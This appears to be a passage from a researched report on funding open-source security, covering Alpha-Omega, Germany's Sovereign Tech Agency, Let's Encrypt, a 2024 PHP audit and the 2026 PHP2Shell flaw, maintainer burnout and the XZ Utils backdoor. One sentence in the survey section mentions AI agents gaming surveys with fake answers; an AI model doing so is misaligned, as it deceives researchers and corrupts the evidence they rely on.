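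The running totals fit this explanation. Alpha-Omega had paid out $4.9 million by the end of 2023. Adding $4.55 million would give about $9.4 million, yet the fund put its total since 2022 at nearly $8.6 million. Recipients must therefore have used only about $4.05 million by the end of 2023 and carried some $0.85 million into 2024. Grants made in December 2023 could account for most of that, since the Linux kernel alone received $620,000 that month. If nearly $6 million is the cash that went out in 2024, then roughly $2.3 million of it was for use in 2025:

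4.55 − 0.85 + 2.3 = 6.0 (in millions of dollars)

The lower figure better shows how much security work was done in 2024, and the higher one how much the sponsors' money was growing. Cash payments roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024. Comparing the two annual reports directly gives growth of 60%, but that compares money paid in one year with money used in the next.

### What the salaries bought

Of Alpha-Omega's 2024 money, $2.86 million (63%) went to security staff, 15% to package registries, 14% to audits and repairs, and 9% to experiments. At OpenSSF's planning rate of $300,000 per person, the staffing money would pay for nine or ten people for a year, or about one for each of the ten organisations where Alpha-Omega was supporting security staff.

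One person can do a fair amount to improve a project's security. The Python Software Foundation, the charity behind the Python language, hired Seth Larson as a security developer in residence, a specialist paid to work inside the project over a long period. Larson automated the foundation's vulnerability records, tightened the process for building Python releases, and wrote guides that the Linux kernel project used when it set up its own system for issuing CVE numbers. Before the grants, three part-time volunteers handled security for the Rust language and could only react to problems. The Rust Foundation then hired two full-time engineers.

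The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts more than 400 projects, built a team whose engineers wrote Otterdog, a tool that checks and corrects the security settings of code repositories. Over a third of Eclipse's organisations on GitHub had adopted it by the end of 2023, according to Alpha-Omega's *Alpha Omega Grantee Outcomes By Investment 2023* (2024). A year later the foundation was enforcing its policies on 81% of its repositories and required two-factor authentication for all of them.

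The people who received the money reported these results, and the funder published them. The Eclipse figures are among the better ones, because someone else could check a repository's settings. Node.js, software that runs JavaScript on servers, doubled its security releases, but as with OpenSSL's vulnerability count after 2014, the increase could be a good or a bad sign. At the end of 2023, Alpha-Omega called its measurement of impact "largely anecdotal" and thought this acceptable for now.

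The way the fund chooses recipients also makes its results look better. It looks for organisations that are ready to start and can already hire and manage specialists. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting money, but the understaffed OpenSSL of early 2014 would have struggled to qualify. A project with a single maintainer gets help only indirectly, through the registry or foundation it belongs to.

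Behlendorf expected these foundations to pay for their own security teams in the long run. By the end of 2023, Rust and Eclipse had put security in their annual budgets. But Alpha-Omega had learned that self-funding would take years, and it began planning for longer support because losing the new staff would do lasting damage. For 2025, it aimed for a third of its recipients to get security money from at least one other source. A foundation could count towards that target and still rely on Alpha-Omega for most of its security budget.

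Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) still lists all four foundations that received grants in the first year as current recipients. The staff had kept their jobs for about three years, a good record in this field, mainly because three very large companies kept paying. In March 2026, those companies and others committed a further $12.5 million. Nobody yet knows what would happen if one of the three left.

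### Germany as a customer

Germany's economics ministry launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in October 2022. It began inside SPRIND, a government-owned innovation agency, and became the Sovereign Tech Agency two years later. In those two years it put more than €23 million into about 60 projects, an average of roughly €380,000 each. GNOME, a desktop for Linux, received €1 million, Log4j nearly €600,000 and the video software FFmpeg about €158,000.

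The German agency signs contracts for specified work, which the maintainers usually propose. Unlike OpenSSL's commercial contracts before 2014, these cover neglected jobs such as writing tests, clearing old code and improving the release process. They suit maintainers who know what their project needs and have someone free to do it, but are less useful to a maintainer whose main problem is a steady stream of small requests, none of which would make a sensible contract.

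The agency added a fellowship for such maintainers, starting with a small pilot group. It pays them for their time, including time spent reviewing changes and answering reports, so they do not have to invent a project to get paid. This is close to what Marquess wanted for OpenSSL.

Civil servants and specialists at the agency choose the projects, so no technology company has a vote, but the agency depends on Germany's yearly budget. It outlasted the governing coalition that created it, which collapsed in November 2024. Its spending has grown, but the evidence of results is less impressive. The agency can list contracts and completed tasks, but these only describe the work it bought. An estimate of what the same projects would have done without the money would be far more useful to other funders.

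Public and private funders have begun to support the same organisations. In June 2025 the agency paid for security training at Eclipse, where Alpha-Omega was paying for the security team. The course drew 137 people, and Eclipse shared the recordings with Alpha-Omega's other recipients. This overlap is efficient, but it makes it harder to tell which funder caused an improvement.

### Foundations that study the problem

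Private foundations have done more to explain the shortage of maintainers than to pay them. The Ford Foundation supported *Roads and Bridges*, Nadia Eghbal's 2016 report, which compared open-source software to neglected public infrastructure. Ford and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation later funded research on how people maintain such software. This work helped later funders make their case, but it did not provide anyone to fix vulnerabilities.

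Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gave money more directly. It started an open-source support programme in 2015 with $1 million and added $500,000 in 2016 for security audits and repairs. In 2017 it gave the Python Software Foundation $170,000 to finish a new version of PyPI, Python's package registry. Mozilla suspended the programme around 2020, when it was cutting staff. The new registry is still in use, so a short grant can have a lasting effect when it pays for something that an existing organisation is ready to run.

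Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, made a longer commitment in 2022, announcing $40 million over five years for software engineers at four universities. The engineers were to build and maintain scientific software, so security was at most a by-product. The length of the commitment is still instructive, because a university can recruit a good engineer far more easily for a five-year post than for a one-year grant.

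### A charity that runs a service

The Internet Security Research Group, a US charity, took another route. Since 2015 its main project, Let's Encrypt, has issued the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser and allow an encrypted connection. Site owners previously had to buy most certificates and install them by hand. Let's Encrypt gives them away and lets software renew them. After Heartbleed, site owners were slow to replace their certificates, a problem that more funding for OpenSSL could not have fixed but that this kind of automation helps with.

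The charity expected to need $2.9 million to run Let's Encrypt in 2017, about as much as Alpha-Omega gave away in 2023. Hundreds of millions of websites now use Let's Encrypt. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% when the service opened to about 80% four years later. Let's Encrypt contributed by removing the cost, which had been the best excuse for not encrypting, but browser makers were also pressing sites to encrypt over the same period.

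Companies, foundations and individual donors all contribute to Let's Encrypt, and most sponsors renew each year. This income is formally no more secure than the Initiative's was, but sponsors can see what they are paying for. They would also notice quickly if the service stopped, because its certificates expire within months and a large part of the web would soon show security warnings. Varian's free-rider problem remains, but the service needs so little money relative to its use that a few dozen willing sponsors are enough.

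The charity has since used its standing to take on less visible work. Its Prossimo project funds replacements for software written in languages that allow memory errors like Heartbleed. One replacement, Rustls, does the same job as OpenSSL's TLS code. Alpha-Omega gave Prossimo $530,000 in 2023.

### The shocks of 2025

Three events in 2025 tested how much open-source security depended on the US government.

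In March the president ordered the US Agency for Global Media to cut its activities to the legal minimum, and the agency moved to end its grant to the Open Technology Fund. Congress finances the fund to support tools against censorship and surveillance, and Alpha-Omega had named it as one of the new sources of security money for its own recipients. The fund sued. Let's Encrypt was among the projects that stood to lose money, but it had many other sponsors and kept issuing certificates. A small project that relied on the fund for most of its income could not have carried on so easily.

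In April the CVE catalogue also nearly lost its only large funder, the US government. MITRE, the non-profit company that runs the catalogue for the government, warned on the 15th that its contract would lapse the next day. Vulnerability scanners, software vendors and security teams around the world refer to CVE numbers, and no second body was ready to issue them. The catalogue survived because so many organisations needed it. The government's cybersecurity agency extended the contract at the last moment, for 11 months, and some members of the CVE board announced a new foundation to give the catalogue a broader base.

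In October 2025, the Python Software Foundation turned down $1.5 million over two years from the National Science Foundation by withdrawing its proposal. Alpha-Omega reported that Larson had worked on revisions to the proposal that summer. The money would have paid for tools to check packages for malicious code as people uploaded them to PyPI. The terms required the charity to confirm that it ran no programmes promoting diversity, equity and inclusion in breach of federal anti-discrimination law. This applied to everything the charity did, and the government could have reclaimed money already spent.

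The grant would have added about 15% to the foundation's annual budget of roughly $5 million, so refusing it was expensive. The foundation could afford to refuse because the grant was for new work. Larson and a second engineer, Mike Fiedler, were already working on vulnerabilities and on malware in PyPI. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic promised the foundation $1.5 million over two years, with an emphasis on security. This pledge replaced the sum within three months of the refusal, which few charities can expect.

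### Who came through, and why

Having several funders seems to have helped most. Let's Encrypt and the Python Software Foundation could each lose a government grant without closing anything important, but the CVE catalogue could not. Alpha-Omega is somewhere in between. It has three main sponsors, but they are all large technology companies and might well cut spending in the same downturn.

Having an employer also helped. Alpha-Omega's longest-running grants went to foundations that could hire someone, manage them and look for the next source of money. The Initiative had supported individual developers and rival teams, and it stopped renewing its grants for timekeeping software. But Alpha-Omega deliberately chose capable foundations, which might have kept their security staff under other arrangements too.

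Funders pay attention when a failure would be visible, as the CVE deadline showed, and this favours services over prevention. Users see no browser warning when a maintainer stops reading code, and OpenSSF's emergency team never had such a deadline.

The evidence for all of this is thin because there are only a handful of cases, and most of the newer funds are less than five years old. Programmes that fade also leave fewer reports than those that continue, so the record makes survival look more common than it is. Most importantly, a fund can survive without making software safer. Alpha-Omega's renewals show that Google, Microsoft and Amazon were satisfied, perhaps with good reason, but the fund has not published a comparison that would convince a sceptic.

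### What permanent money would cost

An endowment would remove the need for yearly renewals. A charity invests a sum and spends only a small share of it each year, so that the sum keeps its value. If the work costs *C* a year and the charity spends a fraction *r* of its investments, the endowment has to be

*E* = *C* / *r*

A cautious charity might spend 4% of its endowment each year. At that rate, funding one security engineer at OpenSSF's figure of $300,000 a year would take an endowment of $7.5 million. Sustaining Alpha-Omega's 2025 grants of $5.8 million would take $145 million, almost exactly what OpenSSF wanted to spend in two years under its 2022 plan. The companies' pledges of $30 million could have paid for 100 years of an engineer's time if spent directly, or for four engineers permanently if endowed.

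Whether to spend the money now or endow a post depends on the work. A backlog of old faults is worth clearing at once, because attackers can exploit them until they are fixed. Triage and releases never end, and maintainers most need a steady salary for that work. A funder could split the money between the two, but endowing even one post would cost more than any single grant Alpha-Omega made in 2023.

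Few funders have tried an endowment. The Wikimedia Foundation built one of $100 million between 2016 and 2021, but it could ask Wikipedia's millions of readers for donations. A software library that runs inside other programs has no such audience. The Open Source Endowment, a charity that investors and well-known programmers set up to support maintainers, opened to the public in early 2026 with about $750,000 in commitments. At 4% a year, that would yield $30,000, enough to pay one engineer for about five weeks.

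## What does a paid security audit achieve, and what does it leave undone?

A funder who cannot endow a salary can still buy a security audit, in which outside specialists review a project's code and design for a limited time and list the problems they find. An audit has a fixed price and an end date, and it produces a report, which helps explain why most of the funders since 2014 have paid for some.

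In 2024, PHP, a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites, had its first outside audit in years. During the repairs that followed, a developer noticed another fault, which the project left unfixed for two years. In October 2026, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline because of it.

### How an audit works

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for the PHP audit. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a four-person non-profit in Chicago, organised it, and the French security firm Quarkslab did the work in 57 days. The stages below are typical, and most details come from *PHP-SRC audit* (Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues, 2025).

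1. The parties agree on a scope. PHP's developers and OSTIF chose which parts of the code to examine, and the developers set aside a fixed version for the auditors. The list included database connections, file uploads, encryption and PHP-FPM, a program that runs PHP alongside a web server.
2. The auditors write a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they could reach and what they would gain. Quarkslab considered three kinds of attacker: a visitor to a website, a programmer on a shared server, and an operator with limited control over the settings.
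3. They read the code. In PHP's database driver they found that a malicious database server could obtain fragments of other queries from PHP's memory. The flaw resembled Heartbleed, and one suggested repair was again a length check.
4. They test the running program, often by fuzzing it with malformed input. Quarkslab did this for parts of PHP-FPM and used tests to check suspicions that came up while reading.
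5. They write a report that rates each finding by its likely impact and how easily someone could exploit it.
6. The project's developers fix the problems. Auditors recommend repairs, but the developers usually have to write, test and release them.
7. The auditors check the repairs. Quarkslab did so after a later audit of PHP's documentation, according to OSTIF.

Much depends on the first two steps. The budget did not cover the whole codebase, according to *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) from the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the language's developers. Quarkslab concentrated on PHP-FPM because it is the preferred way to run PHP with recent versions of the Apache web server. The attack that caused the alarm in 2026 worked most directly against mod_php, an older arrangement in which PHP runs inside Apache. The fault was in PHP's memory management, which was not on the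 audit's list of priorities.

Auditors and developers can also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Quarkslab reported that a bad user number in a settings file could repeatedly crash PHP-FPM's worker processes. PHP's maintainers called this an ordinary bug because their threat model excludes attackers who can edit the settings.

### What an audit costs

OSTIF publishes totals for its audit programmes, which allow rough averages. The table draws on OSTIF (2026) for the German agency and OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) for OSTIF as a whole. Figures for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other cloud software, come from OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2026).

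| Programme | Money | Audits | Average per audit | Findings | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Agency, 2024–2025 | $642,000 | 9 | $71,000 | 66 | 6 |
| CNCF, 2025 | Over $500,000 | 8 published, 13 finished or under way | $38,000–63,000 | 112 | 13 |
| All of OSTIF's work, 2025 | $2.8 million | 24 published | $117,000 | 231 | 16 |

The programmes overlap and cover different periods, so the first two rows are not simply parts of the third. The agency's nine audits in the table do not include PHP. The average of $117,000 is probably too high, since some of the money must have gone to unfinished audits. OSTIF had 25 engagements under way in January 2026. The average also includes OSTIF's overhead, about 13% of the total. Even so, it is little more than half the amount OpenSSF's 2022 plan allowed per review.

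OSTIF keeps prices down by defining the work precisely, choosing among security firms and splitting costs among funders. By the end of 2024 it had completed more than 100 audits, which produced over 1,000 findings in total, according to OSTIF (2025). In 2025 it worked with eight firms and ten funders, and 49 projects benefited.

Similar grants can pay for different kinds of work. For LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, the auditors worked entirely on fuzzing. They repaired the project's setup on OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, and extended the tests to cover 2.4 million lines of code, up from 1.1 million. They also fixed 11 security problems the service had flagged, eight of which corrupted memory. For curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the auditors reviewed one new component and made only two informational findings, but they also added fuzz tests that the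 project can keep running. A clean result from a competent reviewer has some value too, so judging the curl audit by its findings alone would undervalue it.

Serious findings are fairly rare. Only 16 of the 231 findings in 2025 were critical or high severity, fewer than one per audit, while 181 were low or informational. Dividing the full $2.8 million by 16 gives $175,000 for each serious flaw, but that money also paid for tests, threat models and minor repairs.

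### Did projects fix 98% of the findings?

On its website, OSTIF puts the share of the 231 findings that projects have fixed at over 98%. The annual report gives a lower figure. According to its breakdown, projects fixed all 16 critical or high findings and all 34 medium ones, but only 80% of the other 181. That makes about 195 fixes, or 84%:

(16 + 34 + 0.80 × 181) / 231 ≈ 0.84

To pass 98%, projects would have had to fix at least 177 of the 181 minor findings. They may have made more repairs between the two counts, or one of the figures may be wrong. The difference matters little for safety because it concerns only the least serious findings.

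A larger weakness is that both percentages cover only what the auditors reported. A funder can't use them to determine how many flaws the auditors missed, how long the repairs took or whether users installed them.

It can also be unclear what "fixed" means. In April 2025, seven months after Quarkslab completed the first version of its report, the PHP Foundation announced that PHP's developers had addressed every issue from the audit, and OSTIF reported that they had resolved the findings. But Quarkslab's own announcement (Bossuat, Loayza Meneses et al., 2025) withheld the details of two findings, one of them rated high, because the fixes were "complex and in progress". *Security audit of PHP* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes a message to a security mailing list in which Alan Coopersmith pointed out that the CVE entry for the high-rated finding was still unpublished.

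CNCF has a good way to press projects to fix what an audit finds. A project must complete an audit and deal with the findings before it can "graduate" to the highest level of maturity, which helps it win companies' trust. OSTIF has audited 48% of CNCF's projects, and between 2021 and 2025 those projects fixed 131 critical and high-severity findings. PHP had no comparable status to gain, because it was already running most of the web.

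### The fault PHP could not agree how to fix

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. In 2024, a developer contracted by the Foundation was fixing a problem Quarkslab had found and noticed signs of another. PHP limits how much memory a request can use. If a request reached the limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as complete, which corrupted its memory.

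The danger was remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's server. The developers considered how such an attack might work, but nobody found a way to carry it out, and other flaws had clearer consequences.

There had been earlier hints of the fault. *php2shell* (2026), by Calif, the security firm that eventually proved the attack, notes that the researcher Stefan Esser found a remote attack through PHP's memory limit in 2004. In 2020 a user reported that running out of memory left temporary files behind, but the report led to little action. Calif credits the 2024 auditors with rediscovering the fault, while the Foundation says a developer came across it during repairs. The Foundation's account is more likely to be right because the Foundation was closer to the events. If so, the fault was not one of Quarkslab's 27 findings, and PHP could have fixed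 all 27 without fixing it.

PHP's security team drafted several repairs. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), one would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to overload servers, and a third would have required changes to thousands of add-ons that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus and feared releasing the wrong fix. Only a few developers knew this part of PHP well enough, and they had plenty of other work. The repair stalled and restarted for months.

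In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, Greig (2026) describes this as a decision not to act. If the Foundation's account is right, the developers tried to act but could not settle on a fix. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making process and lack of resources.

The low priority was understandable, because Quarkslab's scale rates even a flaw that gives an attacker complete control as only medium if it is very difficult to discover and exploit. This is a sensible way to sort a long list of flaws, but a rating is outdated as soon as somebody works out the attack.

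### Ten weeks of repairs

PHP gained more people working on security in 2026. In May, the PHP Foundation created an Ecosystem Security Team with a grant from Alpha-Omega. Volker Dusch, an experienced PHP developer, took the one paid post, working full-time for six months as security engineer in residence, according to Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*. The PHP Foundation (2026) wanted someone whom both researchers and maintainers would trust in an emergency. Alexandre Daubois joined the Foundation in July to help with vulnerability reports, and Daniel Scherzer followed in September to make the code harder to attack.

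Calif began examining PHP on 30 July under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. It did not expect to find anything critical, because others had already searched PHP extensively with AI tools. But one of its researchers had followed Esser's work for years and looked for faults of the same kind. On 11 August Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security firm Wiz later found further ways to exploit it.

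The repair then became the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation. Three developers, Ilija Tovilo, Arnaud Le Blanc and Jakub Zelenka, had to find every place in PHP's code where the error could occur, because missing one would mean another release. They could drop their other work because the Foundation pays all three full time (Barnes 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*).

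Meanwhile, the team had to prepare the companies and projects downstream. PHP publishes source code, but most users install a ready-made version from a distributor such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat. These distributors needed time to build and test their packages. The team also helped them adapt the fix to old versions that PHP no longer supported, and worked with Cloudflare and similar firms on filters to protect sites that were slow to update.

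All this competed for time with ordinary triage. From July to mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

PHP released the fix on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. It also repaired a related flaw, in which a fatal error could leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request.

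### How the secret got out

The original release date was 22 October. On the afternoon of the 20th, the two CVE numbers began circulating online with an incorrect severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) reports that the security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws were real. PHP brought the release forward by a day. Releasing any sooner would have left many users waiting for their distributor's package.

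That evening Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. It deleted the video, but copies spread. Early the next morning Chainguard, which supplies secured software images, released its fixed version of PHP more than six hours before anyone else, letting anyone compare the old and new files to work out the flaw.

Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified acting early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argued that those reports did not hold up. Lorenc's concern had some basis, though. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches were released, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). But Chainguard protected its own customers by increasing the risk to everyone still waiting.

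The outcome was better than many people feared. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reported nine days later that there had been no initial wave of mass break-ins, and thought the secrecy had largely worked. The flaws were also hard to exploit. Many servers nevertheless remained exposed, and paying PHP's developers does little to protect those that nobody updates. An analysis by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, cited by Greig, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, including at least 758,000 with versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the patch.

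### More flaws in November

Two days after the patches, PHP disclosed another flaw, in the feature that tracks file upload progress. The Foundation left the fix for a routine release because an attack needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings (Constantin, 2026, *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*).

The November release fixed seven critical flaws that allowed remote code execution. One of them existed because an October fix had been incomplete, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). Another flaw, phpAfterShell, followed four days later. It reopened the earlier route of attack when something interrupted PHP while it was overwriting a user's session data. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) explains that an attacker who controlled the new data could then run code on the server.

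These follow-up flaws make the team's hesitation in 2024 easier to understand, because the repair was difficult and a rushed version might have caused new problems. But they are also a reason to have started sooner, when the developers could have released a partial fix and improved it without attackers studying every change.

### Was the audit worth buying?

The audit did lead PHP's developers to the fault. Without Quarkslab's report of a different problem, nobody would have been repairing that code in 2024, and the developers might not have heard of the danger until August 2026. They would then have started without the lessons of two years of discarded designs, which presumably saved them some time.

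But users gained nothing from this early warning for two years. A funder reading the April 2025 announcements would have concluded that the job was finished, when the most dangerous problem it uncovered was still unresolved.

More money for staff would have helped but would not have been enough. The developer who noticed the fault was already working for the Foundation, and Tovilo, Le Blanc and Zelenka had all assisted with the 2024 audit. They had the skill to repair it, but they had other duties and no way to settle which fix to choose. PHP's security team has since begun to allow majority decisions, which costs nothing. The Foundation added that its leadership would now hear much sooner when a serious fix was stuck.

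The Foundation also says that without its funding, several people could not have worked full time on the repair in 2026. It was asking companies for sponsorship when it said so, but the claim is convincing, because volunteers with other jobs could hardly have spent ten weeks on this, including weekends. But Calif's working attack, not the funding, finally made the work urgent, because it ended any doubt that the fault was dangerous.

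Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, argues that companies should contribute people as well as money. Quintin describes systems like PHP as the work of a few volunteers in their free time. The three developers who led this repair were paid, but Quintin is right that there are very few such developers. In August 2026, a company could not have hired replacements who already knew PHP's memory management.

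At OpenSSF's planning rate of $300,000 a year, employing three developers for 71 days would cost about $175,000. That is more than any of the average audit prices above, and it excludes the work of Dusch, Daubois and all the distributors. OpenSSL's developers also took a year or more to act on their 2015 audit. An audit grant for a project like PHP should set aside at least as much for repairs as for the audit, and name someone to choose between competing fixes if the developers cannot agree.

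## What do maintainers say they need?

The PHP Foundation could put three salaried developers on a single repair. Most projects have none, and many depend on one person who works on them in the evenings. When researchers ask these maintainers what would help, many say they want pay, but they also want things that a grant cannot easily supply, such as a colleague they trust.

### Whom the researchers asked

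The most recent figures come from Sam Boysel and Anni Lai's survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, published in the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (2026). They recruited respondents through the foundation's newsletters and social media and through partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the study (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). On projects with more than 50 contributors, 63% of maintainers were concerned about burnout and 60% about the quality of contributions. In the same report, Carter presents this as burnout overtaking quality, but the sample is so small that a three-point gap could be chance.

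The Linux Foundation gave respondents a discount on its courses, a modest reward that may still attract fake answers. Hilary Carter, who runs the foundation's research, discussed with the technology news site TFiR how AI agents have begun to game surveys.

The most quoted numbers come from Tidelift, a company that sells subscriptions to businesses and uses the money to pay maintainers. More than 400 maintainers answered its survey in mid-2024, but *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* (Grams, 2024) does not explain how Tidelift found them. Sixty per cent called themselves unpaid hobbyists, the same share as in 2023. Of all respondents, 44% were unpaid and would have liked pay, and 16% were unpaid and did not want it. Another 24% earned some of their income from maintenance, and 12% earned most or all of it that way. Tidelift had a commercial interest in these results, and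 it may have reached people who already hoped for pay more easily than others.

In the same survey, 60% of maintainers had quit or considered quitting, according to Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*. Many of them had probably only considered it. In Tidelift's previous survey, 22% had quit a project and 36% had only considered it, according to Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*. The most common reasons were competing demands from life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%). Poor pay came lower, at 38%. A salary would help with competing demands, and perhaps with burnout, but a funder is unlikely to restore someone's interest.

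The Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers surveyed a larger group of nearly 1,200 contributors in 2020. On average, they spent 2.27% of their open-source time on security, or about 14 minutes in a ten-hour week, and did not want to spend much more. One called security "a soul-withering chore". Employers paid about half of these respondents to contribute, so lack of pay cannot fully explain why they spent so little time on security. They also ranked learning, creative work and making an impact above money, as did Tidelift's respondents, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers*.

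Ayala, Tung and Garcia (2024) chose their sample more carefully for *A Mixed-Methods Study of Open-Source Software Maintainers On Vulnerability Management*. They used GitHub's public vulnerability database to identify 1,920 projects that had already had to deal with a vulnerability, and contacted only maintainers who publicly listed a way to reach them. Eighty answered a survey, and 22 of those gave interviews lasting about 52 minutes. Forty-nine of the 80 said their project had no funding, and 51 had no background in security.

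Respondents to the survey listed their difficulties and wishes in their own words, so the counts reflect only what came to mind. Someone who did not mention money might still have accepted it. The most common wish was for help analysing and triaging reports (39 people), followed by help setting up security features (37) and money specifically for security (32).

### What cash can buy

| Need | Evidence | Can cash buy it? |
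|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% of Tidelift's respondents were unpaid and wanted pay | Yes |
| Time | 25 of the 80 maintainers whom Ayala and colleagues surveyed were short of it | Only if there is enough to replace other work |
| A second trusted maintainer | 61% of Tidelift's unpaid maintainers worked alone | It can buy the hours but not the trust |
| Security expertise | 35 of the 80 had trouble understanding vulnerabilities or repairing them | Yes, though an outside expert must learn the code |
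| Legal and administrative help | Individuals can find it legally complicated to accept donations | Yes, most cheaply through a shared foundation |
| Fewer bad reports | 24 of the 80 complained of noise from security tools | It can pay someone to sort them, but not stop them arriving |

Small grants rarely buy much time. Some companies let their employees vote on which projects to support, but *Public-Private Funding Models in Open Source Software Development* (Osborne, 2024) reports that such funds typically award no more than $10,000 over a year. At OpenSSF's planning rate of $300,000 a year, that pays for less than two weeks of work. Maintainers can't leave a job for that amount, so they still work on their projects in the evenings. Larger funds have reached few maintainers. In Tidelift's 2024 survey, only 3% had received income from open-source foundations and 1% from governments.

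Finding a second maintainer is harder. Paid maintainers were much less likely to work alone (26%, against 61% of unpaid ones), but Grams points out that the cause could run either way. Pay may attract helpers, or large projects may attract both pay and helpers. The shortage has already weakened one security standard. SLSA, a set of rules for protecting software from tampering, dropped its requirement that two people review every change because so many projects have only one maintainer.

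One maintainer told IT Brew that most maintainers look for a successor by teaching newcomers and hoping that a few stay (*The challenge of continuity in open-source development*, 2026). This maintainer eventually found someone to take over an email-testing library. Norbert De Langen, who inherited the interface tool Storybook, tried to make himself unnecessary by recruiting as many good contributors as possible and asking to speak to people in person, according to the Linux Foundation's *Lessons from Maintainers of the World’s Most Critical Software* (2023). A grant could pay for the hours this takes, but it could not ensure that a newcomer becomes trustworthy before the grant ends.

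Some security help costs very little, such as telling maintainers about tools they can already use. Of the 80 maintainers in the 2024 study, 21 had not switched on any of three free GitHub features for receiving reports or publishing warnings, and lack of awareness was the most common barrier. Other problems are outside a project's control. GitHub let maintainers prepare a fix in a private copy of their code, but automated tests would not run there. Some maintainers moved the work to a separate private repository, and others ran the tests on their own computers. GitHub could have solved this for everyone, so a funder would have done better to press GitHub than to pay each project to work around it.

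Money is better suited to administrative work. Tidelift's 2023 survey report described governments and industry asking maintainers to do extra work to meet security standards, according to Security Magazine's *Over half of maintainers unaware of new security standards initiatives*. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery, a computing society, also want projects to put more effort into documentation and fundraising. A lone maintainer has to learn each of these jobs, but a foundation can employ one person to do them for dozens of projects.

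Paying for reports can make the last problem in the table worse. Three of the 22 interviewees wanted a fund to reward people who find real vulnerabilities, but five complained of reporters who only wanted money. AI has since made it easier to submit plausible but worthless work. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers in 2026 guessed that a quarter of the code changes they received were low-quality AI output, though curl's security reports had improved greatly by April.

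### Burnout

To study why maintainers burn out, psychologist Miranda Heath reviewed academic research, analysed 57 pieces by members of the open-source community and interviewed seven developers. The software company Sentry paid for the work through a scheme that encourages companies to fund open source, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*. Most of the written material came from white men. This method can identify causes of burnout but not measure how common each one is.

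Heath (2026) lists five causes: difficulty getting paid, the workload, unrewarding work, hostile behaviour and "hyper-responsibility", a sense of owing something to everyone who uses the project. The first two often occur together, because a maintainer with a full-time job does a second, unpaid one at night. Pay could relieve both, but it would do less about hostile users and might strengthen the feeling of responsibility. Besides pay, Heath proposes sharing the maintenance work and building a stronger community among developers.

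Heath argues in *Burnout in Open Source* that exhausted maintainers are a security risk because they miss flaws and fail to notice malicious helpers. The second failure had already happened when Heath wrote.

### How an attacker became a maintainer

XZ Utils is a set of free data compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it for well over a decade, largely alone and without pay.

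1. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes to the project's mailing list.
2. From April 2022, accounts in the names of Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained about slow progress. They had almost no other presence online, and investigators suspect that the attacker controlled them.
3. In June, Collin wrote that long-term mental health problems had limited his ability to care for the project, and reminded the list that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested handing it over to someone else.
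4. Later that month, Collin described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer already. By early 2023 Jia Tan could add code directly, and in March published a release.
5. In February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in files that looked like test data. A script in the release archive built it into the library, but the public code repository did not contain that script.
6. On several versions of Linux, the OpenSSH server loads the XZ library indirectly. The attacker could therefore use a secret key to run commands on such a machine without logging in. Jia Tan and at least one other account urged Linux distributors to adopt the new release.
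7. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running speed tests when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power and taking half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024.

By then, the first infected release was five weeks old. Some test versions of Linux included it, but the major distributors had not yet added it to the stable versions that most servers run. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-3094. "Jia Tan" is probably a false name, and more than one person may have used it.

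### Would a grant have prevented it?

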